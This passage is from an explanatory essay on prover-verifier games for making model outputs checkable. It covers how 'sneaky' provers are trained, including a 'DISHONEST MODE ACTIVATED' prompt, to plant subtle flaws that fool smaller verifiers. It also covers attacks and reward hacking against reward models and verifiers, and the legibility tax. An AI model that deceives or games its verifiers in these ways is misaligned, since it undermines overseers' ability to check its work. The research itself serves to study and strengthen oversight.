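1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. In round 0 these come from the initial prover, which sees a few worked examples in its prompt. In later rounds they come in equal shares from the initial prover and the prover of each earlier round. Half of each share is correct and half is incorrect.
2. They train a fresh copy of the small model to score these solutions.
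3. They freeze the verifier and train a fresh copy of the large model against it, on the prover's half of the problems. For each problem, the prover gets either the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
4. Solutions from the newly trained prover enter the verifier's data for the next round.

No weights carry over between rounds, and the number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay the same. The round 4 verifier therefore differs from the round 0 verifier only in the solutions it was trained on. Without the old solutions in the mixture, the verifier might again be fooled by earlier tricks.

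A single model plays both prover roles, and only its instructions differ. In the helpful role, its instructions are to give a detailed explanation and a final answer. For the sneaky role, the researchers add a paragraph headed "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED", which instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out. The paragraph presents the flaw as a study aid for the user.

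### The verifier's loss

The verifier gives each solution a score $V(x,z)$, which can be any number. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\big[-\log \sigma\big((V(x,z_1)-V(x,z_2))\cdot s\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[V(x,z)^2\big]\Big]$$

where $s$ is 1 if only the first solution is correct, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both are correct or both are incorrect. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the verifier gives the correct solution a 1 and the incorrect one a 2. The difference, counted in favour of the correct one, is −1, and the loss is 1.31. If the verifier swaps the two scores, the loss falls to 0.31. A pair with $s = 0$ adds a constant 0.69 to this part of the loss, so the verifier learns nothing from comparing its members.

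The paper's formula is missing the minus sign before the logarithm. Minimising it as printed would teach the verifier to rank incorrect solutions above correct ones, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

The first term depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would do as well as 2 and 1. The second term, with its small weight $\lambda$, fixes the level of the scores by pulling them towards zero. This matters later because one of the prover's rewards includes a fixed penalty of −2, which works as a penalty only if it is lower than the scores solutions usually get. Kirchner and colleagues found that an ordinary cross-entropy loss, computed on each solution separately, led to much the same overall behaviour, and they chose the pairwise version because it was convenient to implement.

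### Three rewards for the prover

The prover trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. A small penalty also discourages the prover from drifting far from its starting point. The researchers compared three rewards.

The signed reward, which they call signed relative convincingness, starts by subtracting the average score of the batch from each solution's score. Call the result $V'$. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and let $h$ be 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Then

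$$R_{\text{signed}} = \begin{cases} c \cdot h \cdot V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correctness-gated reward is the verifier's raw score if the solution's correctness matches the prover's role, and −2 otherwise. The score-only reward is always the raw score, as in ordinary training against a reward model.

Suppose the verifier scores four solutions to one problem 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the second and third are correct. The average is 0.5, so the values of $V'$ are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The table shows the solutions' rewards, including what they would earn if they came from the sneaky role.

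| Solution | Score | Correct? | Signed, helpful | Gated, helpful | Score only | Signed, sneaky | Gated, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | No | −1.5 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Third | 0 | Yes | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Fourth | −1 | No | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The score-only reward favours the first solution, a convincing mistake. The other two rewards favour the second solution in the helpful role and the first in the sneaky role, as intended. They differ most on the third solution, which is correct but unconvincing. In the helpful role, both rewards average −0.75 over the batch. An update that compares each reward with this average makes the third solution more likely under the gated reward and slightly less likely under the signed reward. PPO uses a learned estimate instead of the batch average, but the contrast is similar.

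### Why the best reward breaks the theory's conditions

The theorem about equilibria requires that any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, a higher score earns more. The gated reward meets both conditions as long as no score falls to −2 or below. The signed reward can violate both. It violates the first in the helpful role, where the third and fourth solutions both earn −1 although only the third is correct. It also violates the first in the sneaky role, where the second solution, which is correct and therefore doesn't fit, earns −0.5, while the fourth, which fits, earns −1. It violates the second condition whenever two solutions that fit are both below average, since both earn −1 regardless of their scores.

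Kirchner and colleagues deliberately violated the conditions by using a flat −1, which puts being convincing ahead of fitting the role. They found that this helped training converge. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to get answers wrong but was slower to make them convincing. The number of training steps it needed to match the helpful prover's scores fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5, so it gave no steady sign that the verifier was getting stronger.

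The researchers attribute this to the two roles drifting into separate styles. Suppose the sneaky prover opens every solution with "Let us begin" and the helpful prover never does. Most solutions with that opening are wrong, so the next verifier can get a low loss by detecting the phrase, without learning anything about arithmetic. To test for this, the researchers trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. They measured how often it ranked a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the signed reward, this figure approached 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

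This fits the rewards in the table. The gated reward gives the sneaky prover an immediate gain for any wrong answer, however clumsy, whereas the signed reward gives it nothing until the wrong answer is more convincing than average. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the signed reward, using a single size of verifier, and then reused that mixture for the gated reward. They also ran no human tests on the gated version.

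### Attacks on the verifier

With the signed reward, both roles' scores rose steadily within each round. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the researchers ended the round at that point. Reaching that point took more steps in later rounds. The helpful prover's accuracy rose for most of a round and then fell towards the end, possibly because the two provers shared weights.

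The sneaky prover's slower progress is also hard to interpret because it shared weights with the helpful prover, and training for the helpful role might have slowed it. So the researchers trained new provers only to attack, using each of the three rewards in turn. For the signed and gated rewards, they counted an attack as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and these wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the score-only reward, they counted it as successful once maximising the score had pushed the prover's accuracy below 20%.

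Attacks generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. The signed and score-only attacks still worked against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. The researchers didn't try attacks that use the verifier's weights, and they describe their set of attacks as far from complete.

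They also tested whether the verifier could pick correct solutions from the helpful prover. For each problem, they assembled a pool of the prover's solutions, half of them correct, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. It was correct more often in later rounds. But each round's verifier chose among solutions from the same round's prover, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a better verifier and how much from solutions that were easier to judge.

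The incorrect solutions that the verifier still scored highly contained smaller mistakes in later rounds. One from early in round 1 discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length and never made a sensible calculation. One from late in round 3 divided 1,150 square feet by 400 to find how many gallons of paint two flatmates needed. It gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and every later step was consistent with that error. When GPT-4 rated portions of the incorrect solutions, the average rating rose in later rounds, although the worst portion still got a very low rating.

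### Tests with people

The main question was whether this training would help people. As a baseline, the researchers trained the prover for correctness alone, with no verifier. Its accuracy rose well above that of the initial model, but its solutions got longer because it worked through each problem in several ways. Later solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

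The researchers then asked contractors to judge whether solutions were correct within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors could judge the initial model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with those from the correctness-only model. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

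More recent models show a weak version of the same pattern. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem correctly. Using about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, they found a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helped the small models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last in helpfulness, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, came first. The study can't show that training models harder for correctness caused the pattern, because the 12 models differ in many other ways and the study used intermediate reasoning instead of finished solutions.

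With checkability training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the last round, they did about as well as on the initial model's solutions, which were already readable because that model had learned from human-written mathematics. The training therefore preserved legibility while the helpful prover came to solve considerably more problems than the initial model, though somewhat fewer than the model trained only for correctness.

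The researchers randomly assigned solutions to 75 contractors, balancing correct and incorrect ones, and collected about 16,000 judgements. No contractor worked for more than four hours or learned whether a judgement was right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They also excluded problems for which the sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. The results therefore apply to problems of intermediate difficulty for the model.

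The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. Contractors got worse at judging its solutions over the rounds, which matches the finding that its mistakes became subtler. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, and practice could have hidden part of it. In the same pilot, their accuracy on solutions from the score-only training did not change significantly over three rounds, which is slight evidence that fatigue doesn't explain the whole decline.

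### How large should the verifier be?

Training went much the same way for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. But when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the provers were weak. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opened with a long string of phrases about defining "useful concepts", switched from years to dollars, and answered 385. When the verifier had as much compute as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds.

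Kirchner and colleagues suggest a different reason for each failure. A very weak verifier may be unable to check the solutions, so the prover learns whatever meaningless features raise the score. A verifier equal to the prover is so similar to it that the sneaky prover can easily simulate its mistakes, since a solution that looks right to the prover will probably look right to the verifier too. Poorly chosen settings could also explain the failures, because the researchers tuned the mixture of solutions only for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

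Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the idea that similarity is a problem. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, they had 37 models solve problems and check each other's answers across nine sets of tasks. The more alike the solver's and verifier's answers were, the less the verifier's judgement improved the results. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family of models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. These patterns appeared even though no solver was trying to deceive. However, the verifiers were ordinary prompted models, and training them on the solver's mistakes might remove some of the bias. The findings also suggest that a model's family may matter as well as its size, and Kirchner and colleagues drew all their provers and verifiers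 from one family.

The game can also work when the prover and verifier are the same size. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, for both players. A generator took a correct step from a worked solution and tried to make it wrong, and a verifier judged whether the resulting step was correct. The generator earned 1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepted, 0 for a wrong step that it caught, and −1 if the step was still correct. The verifier earned 1 for each right judgement and −1 for each wrong one. Half of the verifier's training data was correct steps and half was errors from current and past generators, much like the mixture in OpenAI's algorithm.

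Juneja and colleagues used the resulting verifier to guide larger models step by step through harder mathematics. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival verifier of this type, but a plain average of the five mathematics benchmarks in their main comparison gives about 2.3 points across four solvers. The verifier is still useful, and corrupting one step may be a more manageable game than inventing a whole deceptive solution. The result is compatible with the failure of OpenAI's equal-sized verifier, because Juneja and colleagues tested whether their verifier improved the solvers' answers, while OpenAI's failed to resist attack over successive rounds.

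### Training on the verifier's score alone

With the score-only reward, the prover no longer has a helpful or sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover to maximise the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, by which point it was clearly exploiting the verifier's mistakes. They then added correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of that run to the verifier's training data and started another round. The prover's reward no longer used the answer key, but the verifier still needed it to learn which solutions were wrong.

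Over-optimisation generally set in later with each round, although there were some setbacks with the verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with between three thousandths and a hundredth of the prover's compute benefited the most. So a verifier can become more robust without an explicit deceiver, because a prover trained to raise its score produces convincing mistakes anyway. But when the researchers attacked these verifiers with the signed and gated rewards, verifiers from later rounds were more robust only in some cases. They also found no good evidence that people could judge the solutions more easily, although the only human data came from the flawed pilot.

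Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a closely related scheme on general instructions, using repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, they collected preferences between the current model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised the answering model against it. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, replaced the human judges so that the researchers could compare the score being optimised with the one treated as true.

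In every version of the method Wolf and colleagues tried, over-optimisation shrank over the rounds but had not disappeared after four, and most versions improved little after the third. Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best. Sampling a fixed amount of data from each round used less computing but did worse. OpenAI's algorithm also keeps the amount of data fixed, so a growing pool might have made its verifiers more robust. This evidence is only suggestive, because Wolf and colleagues' models were tiny, with 410 million parameters for the one giving answers.

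### A reproduction on small open models

OpenAI's experiments covered one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions, and every problem had an answer key. Some of the keys for the generated problems may have been wrong, although the researchers saw no significant effect on the verifier's accuracy. The verifier read a single message and couldn't ask questions, which is the restriction Hammond and Adam-Day object to. Kirchner and colleagues proposed harder mathematics, code and human preferences as next steps.

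The closest published reproduction is in an appendix to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. It also used grade-school mathematics, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round. In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to reach the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data, and the researchers stopped there. This failure is consistent with OpenAI's report that fooling the verifier becomes harder over the rounds.

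The researchers changed several parts of the method in their reproduction. Because training was too slow, they told the sneaky prover the correct answer, so that it didn't have to solve a problem to get it wrong, and rescaled the verifier's scores within each batch. They also used a different reinforcement learning method and trained the verifier with the cross-entropy loss. Their provers had only about five times as many parameters as the verifier, a much smaller gap than in OpenAI's experiment, and the verifier came from a newer family of models. They didn't repeat the separate attacks on the verifier. They also didn't run any tests with people, so the finding that training against a small model helps human readers still rests on OpenAI's 2024 experiment.

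### Harder problems with answer keys

Other groups have trained solvers and verifiers together on harder tasks, mostly to get better solvers. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) divides a solution into short sections and trains a second model to find errors in each. The solver earns reward for sections the second model judges sound and for a correct final answer. On AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, this training raised the accuracy of two open models by 7.3 and 10.0 points over strong baselines. The gains suggest that a co-trained verifier can add useful information even when an answer key exists.

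*$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to write code and to judge it, using a fixed set of tests as the outside check. The resulting model wrote better code than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper also describes a failure it calls the empty solution loop. If the training includes pairs in which both programs are incorrect, the two roles can cooperate at the expense of code quality, because the model earns reward as a judge by writing empty programs that are easy to recognise as wrong. OpenAI's setup gives less opportunity for this, since the prover and the verifier are separate models and the prover earns no more in either its helpful or its sneaky role by writing solutions that are easy to reject.

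### Larger tests without an answer key

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, note that Kirchner and colleagues' method works only where a rule can check the answer. They wanted to apply adversarial training to general-purpose reward models, for which no such rule exists. Their solution was to use a second reward model. An attacker looks for answers that the target rates highly and the second model rates poorly, and its reward for an answer $y$ is

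$$R_{\text{adv}}(y) = \begin{cases} R_1(y) - \lambda R_2(y) & \text{if } R_1(y) > T \\ R_1(y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $T$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough to make the second case always worse than the first, and $\lambda$ is typically above 1. With $\lambda = 2$, an answer that scores 1.2 with the target and −0.8 with the second model earns 2.8. A good answer that scores 1.2 with both earns −1.2.

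The attacker started as an 8-billion-parameter model, yet it succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. These reward models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. A much smaller prover can therefore exploit a large verifier if it is trained to find the verifier's weaknesses.

Training strongly affects how often an attacker succeeds. In a controlled test, the trained attacker found bad answers that the target rated above average for every test prompt, whereas a model that over-optimised the target's score did so for 1.3% of them. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a deceptive prover that was prompted rather than trained to deceive also had limited success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude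 Haiku 4.5 accepted them in 6.1% of runs. A prompt that described the verifier as a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence raised this to 9.1%. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but low acceptance rates with prompted deceivers are weak evidence that a verifier would withstand a trained one.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and a successful attack marked as worse. They trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. RLHF with the repaired models could run for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar benefit with other adversarial methods. Models trained against its hardened reward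 models stayed closer to their starting point, and a model judge preferred their answers.

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between the two reward models, rather than human labels or an answer key, to infer that the attacks were bad answers. They tested this inference against a third, larger reward model that stood in for the true standard. For ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). For the attacker's answers, where disagreement was extreme, the correlation was −0.70. So strong disagreement is a fairly good sign of a bad answer. But if both reward models overrate the same kind of answer, the attacker gets no reward for finding it, and the retrained model keeps the fault.

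## The loss of accuracy, and a second model that rewrites solutions

OpenAI's checkability training kept solutions readable but reduced their accuracy. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the grade-school problems, while the prover trained for correctness alone solved about 80%. The accuracy lost by training a model to be checkable as well as correct is called the legibility tax. With a gap of about 20 percentage points, many developers would probably choose the less legible model.

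The true loss of accuracy might be smaller. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but its solutions were easier to follow, although they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. The helpful prover's accuracy also rose over the rounds, which narrowed the gap.

### Where the accuracy might go

The prover in this experiment writes a single text that serves as both working and explanation. A language model works a problem out by writing, so this text may contain false starts, shorthand and several attempts at the same sum, which make it harder to read. If the verifier's score discourages them, the prover may lose steps it needed to find the answer. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suspect that their estimate of the trade-off between legibility and accuracy is too pessimistic, and that a model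 could stay legible with little or no loss of accuracy if it did its working separately before writing the solution.

The accuracy loss may also come from the helpful and sneaky provers sharing weights, since the same model was also learning to get answers wrong. The signed reward may contribute too, since it gives an unconvincing solution −1 even if the solution is correct. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

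### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn its working into a readable proof. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it, so nothing that happens in the game can make it less accurate. The game has three players:

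- The faithful translator reads the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution. Its final answer should match the solver's, even if the solver is wrong.
- The sneaky translator reads the same material plus the correct answer, and writes a convincing solution that ends in a wrong answer.
- The verifier reads the problem and a rewritten solution, but not the original one, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It learns from an answer key.

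Training proceeds in rounds, as in OpenAI's algorithm, but in the verifier's training data, each round counts twice as much as the one before it.

To calculate the rewards, Kim and Lee sample four rewritings of the same solution and rescale the verifier's scores so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the rescaled score $v'$. Let $c$ be 1 if the solver's answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Then

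$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the final answer does not fit the role} \\ -2 & \text{if it fits and } v' \le 0 \\ v' & \text{if it fits, } v' > 0 \text{ and the role is sneaky} \\ c \cdot v' & \text{if it fits, } v' > 0 \text{ and the role is faithful} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the rescaled scores are 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, and all four answers fit the role. The rewards are:

| Rescaled score | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong | Sneaky |
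|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, a faithful rewriting reaches the same wrong answer, so a high score means that the verifier was fooled. Rewarding this would train the faithful translator to mislead the verifier, as the sneaky one does, and users would read its output. But the faithful translator isn't given the answer key, so it often can't tell whether the solver is right. Its best strategy is probably to write in a way that exposes mistakes, for example by showing every calculation.

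However, the penalty is weaker than it looks, because $v'$ cannot exceed about 1.7 with four samples. A convincing defence of a wrong answer therefore always earns more than the −2 for an unconvincing one. In the example, the most convincing rewriting earns −1.3, while the average reward when the solver is wrong is about −1.4, so training makes even this rewriting slightly more likely. The reward mostly favours defences that are only slightly more convincing than average.

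### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee prove a result similar to OpenAI's. With the verifier as leader, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the game is complete and sound. Soundness means much the same as before.

In OpenAI's version, completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept every one of these solutions. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever it is correct. A solver that gets 43% of its answers wrong fails the original definition but can satisfy the new one. Kim and Lee consider their definition more natural, because a model can give checkable proofs for some problems and wrong answers to others. But a model that is always wrong trivially satisfies it, so the definition is useful only alongside a good solver.

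Most of the proof follows the earlier one. The main addition is that if a rewriting changed the solver's answer, the faithful translator could get a higher reward by restoring the original answer.

The theorem assumes that a rewriting with the right kind of answer always earns more when the verifier finds it more convincing. This includes faithful rewritings of wrong answers, but in training those earn less when the verifier finds them more convincing. The theorem therefore describes a somewhat different game from the one Kim and Lee used in training.

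### The test on grade-school problems

Kim and Lee used the same two models as in their reproduction of OpenAI's game, with Llama-2-7b-chat as both solver and translator. They trained on 16,000 problems for eight rounds and tested on 1,024 others.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
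| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax, which was nearly 35 points in the ordinary game, almost disappeared. But the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the high accuracy mainly shows that the translator can copy the answer it was given. It matters more whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check.

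There is little evidence on this. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in round 2 than in round 1, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee also observed that the faithful rewritings generally became shorter and more structured. But they ran no tests with people and didn't report how often the verifier judged the rewritings correctly. In a preliminary experiment with an even smaller verifier, they saw limited improvement in legibility.

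One of their published samples shows that a shorter solution can be harder to check, though it is only one example. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. The question asks for the total, which is 168. Before training, the faithful translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. By round 8, it calculated 126 and then stated 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's round 8 solution had the same two steps and gave 126 as the answer. A reader comparing the two would have to notice the missing step and do the sum.

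The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. In the decoupled game, the solver can write up to 2,048 tokens of working before the translator writes a clean version, while the prover in the ordinary game had to write a readable solution without any working beforehand. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the prover's low accuracy, and suggest letting it reason first. If that removed most of the loss, a single model with private working might do as well as a solver and a translator.

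### The tax in reasoning models

Llama-2 dates from 2023. Newer reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate working and then an answer, so their working is already partly separate from their explanation. Several groups have since studied how much accuracy a model loses when the trace itself has to be easy to follow.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, trained two reasoning models with 14 billion parameters each. They cut off each trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and had three "listener" models continue from there. The trained model earned reward whenever a listener reached the same answer as it had, whether or not that answer was correct. The researchers compared this with training for correctness alone and with two ways of combining the aims. One added the two rewards together.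 The other trained for followable reasoning first, and then trained for correctness using only the words of the final answer. These are the plain averages over their four benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Followable reasoning only | 48.1% | 49.3% |
| Both aims, one reward | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| Both aims, trained separately | 53.0% | 53.0% |
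| Correctness only | 54.0% | 54.6% |

With a single reward, accuracy was about 4 points lower than with correctness-only training, but with separate training it was only 1.0 and 1.6 points lower. So separating the aims reduced the loss even though one model did everything. In a test on Qwen3-14B, a model judge rated the reasoning slightly more readable than the original after separate training, and slightly less readable after correctness-only training.

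*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, in which a strong model is trained alongside a weaker, frozen one. The two take turns at random while writing a solution, and the strong model learns from whether the joint solution is correct. On grade-school mathematics, a Llama-2 model's use of a notation that its partner didn't know fell from 99% to 0% within 20 updates, while the model's accuracy stayed above the partner's.

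Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to competition mathematics in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a frozen copy of the original model as its partner. Working alone, the tandem-trained model solved 54.9% of problems in at least one of four attempts, against 55.6% after ordinary training, a difference well within the margin of error. When the partner wrote every other step, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, while the ordinarily trained model kept 94.3%. Penalising the model for departing from its partner's word choices worked less well. A penalty strong enough to raise the share kept to 98.0% lowered solo accuracy by more than five points.

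These results suggest that a large tax is avoidable, but they measure whether another model can continue the reasoning, not whether it can spot a mistake. Jiao and colleagues point out that the partner might succeed by correcting errors or by doing some of the reasoning itself. Roytburg and colleagues compared the two abilities directly. In mathematics, small models were better at judging the traces of reasoning models whose work they could continue. For graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for trace length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science. None of these experiments trained a verifier against a sneaky prover, so the size of the tax in a full verifier game with a modern reasoning model remains unknown.

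### What a rewritten solution shows about the solver

The experiments with listeners and partners put pressure on the reasoning itself, which may teach a model to hide things. A translator avoids this because the solver's working affects its reward only through the final answer. There is also some evidence that people prefer a separate explanation. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that traces from the reasoning model R1 were the most useful for training other models, but that people found them the hardest to understand and the most tiring to read. People rated summaries and explanations written afterwards as easier to follow, although a summary can feel clear without helping anyone find an error.

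A rewritten solution also reveals little about how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer. They instruct the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If the solver guessed 168, the translator could supply a valid calculation, and the reader wouldn't know about the guess. Kirchner and colleagues accept this limitation by defining legibility as whether a reader can verify the solution, regardless of how the prover found it. Verifying the solution is enough for someone who only wants to know if a proof is correct, but not for someone who wants to know whether to trust the solver on the next problem or whether it was pursuing some other goal.

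Mathematicians met a version of this in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published a proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning. It did not release the original output, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the proof that they checked themselves, and one of them, Will Sawin, soon improved on the result with the same approach. The rewritten proof was therefore good enough to verify and build on. But no outside expert had seen the original output, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, so anyone who wanted to know how the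 model found the proof had to rely on OpenAI's edited account.

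## A critic that names one fault and an external tool that checks it

Most of the schemes described so far learn from an answer key. A biography has no final answer to compare with a key. A program can look up each of its claims, but there are so many that checking them all is difficult. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to pick out a claim that is likely to be false, and an external tool then checks only that claim.

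This critic has less power than the verifier in OpenAI's game. It chooses what to check, and the tool's result determines whether the answer passes. If the tool is reliable, a poor critic can let a bad answer through by choosing a true claim to check, but it cannot get a good answer rejected.

### From every criterion to the worst one

Wu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion that applies to the task. A biography has one criterion per claim, namely that the claim is true. A program has one per possible input, namely that it handles the input correctly. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ to prompt $s$ meets criterion $c$, and 0 if it doesn't, and let $C(s)$ be the set of criteria. The prover $\pi$ should make fully correct answers as likely as possible:

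$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\prod_{c \in C(s)} R(s,a,c)\Big]$$

A product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1. The same is true of the smallest factor, so

$$\prod_{c \in C(s)} R(s,a,c) = \min_{c \in C(s)} R(s,a,c)$$

A biography with 19 true claims and one false one scores 0 on both sides. Checking the worst criterion is therefore enough to score an answer, provided someone can find that criterion.

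Finding it is the critic's job. The critic $\pi^c$ reads the prompt and the answer and proposes a criterion. The average of $R$ over its proposals can never be lower than the minimum, and it equals the minimum if the critic names a violated criterion whenever there is one. The search for the worst criterion thus becomes a search for the best critic:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi^c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi^c}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

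The prover tries to raise this quantity and the critic tries to lower it. Only a perfect critic makes it equal to the original goal. The biography with one false claim scores 0 against a perfect critic, an average of 0.6 against a critic that finds the false claim 40% of the time, and an average of 0.95 against one that picks claims at random. A fully correct biography always scores 1, so it scores higher on average even against a weak critic, but only slightly.

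The original goal treats an answer with one error the same as an answer with ten. With an imperfect critic, the answer with one error still tends to score better, because the critic is more likely to miss a single error than to miss all ten. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) pursues the same goal without a critic, using a fixed checker that retrieves evidence and scores an answer 1 only if the evidence supports everything in it. This avoids training a second model, but the checker has to assess the whole answer every time.

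### One round of training

The prover and the critic start as copies of the same open model. For biographies, each round has five steps:

1. The prover writes ten biographies of each of 120 people.
2. The critic names four suspect claims in each biography. For each, it gives a reason, the number of the sentence, and the claim in at most eight words.
3. The tool checks that the sentence really makes this claim, and then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. Without the first check, the critic could earn reward by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the prover.
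4. The prover trains on pairs of biographies of the same person, one that passed and one that failed.
5. The critic trains on pairs of its own proposals about the same biography, one that exposed a real error and one that didn't.

In the paper's outline of the algorithm, each biography is graded on a single proposal, but in an appendix it has to survive all of them. The reported totals suggest that the same four proposals are used for both models. Four checks on each of 1,200 biographies make 4,800 per round, and the 76,800 checks in the largest experiment equal exactly 16 such rounds.

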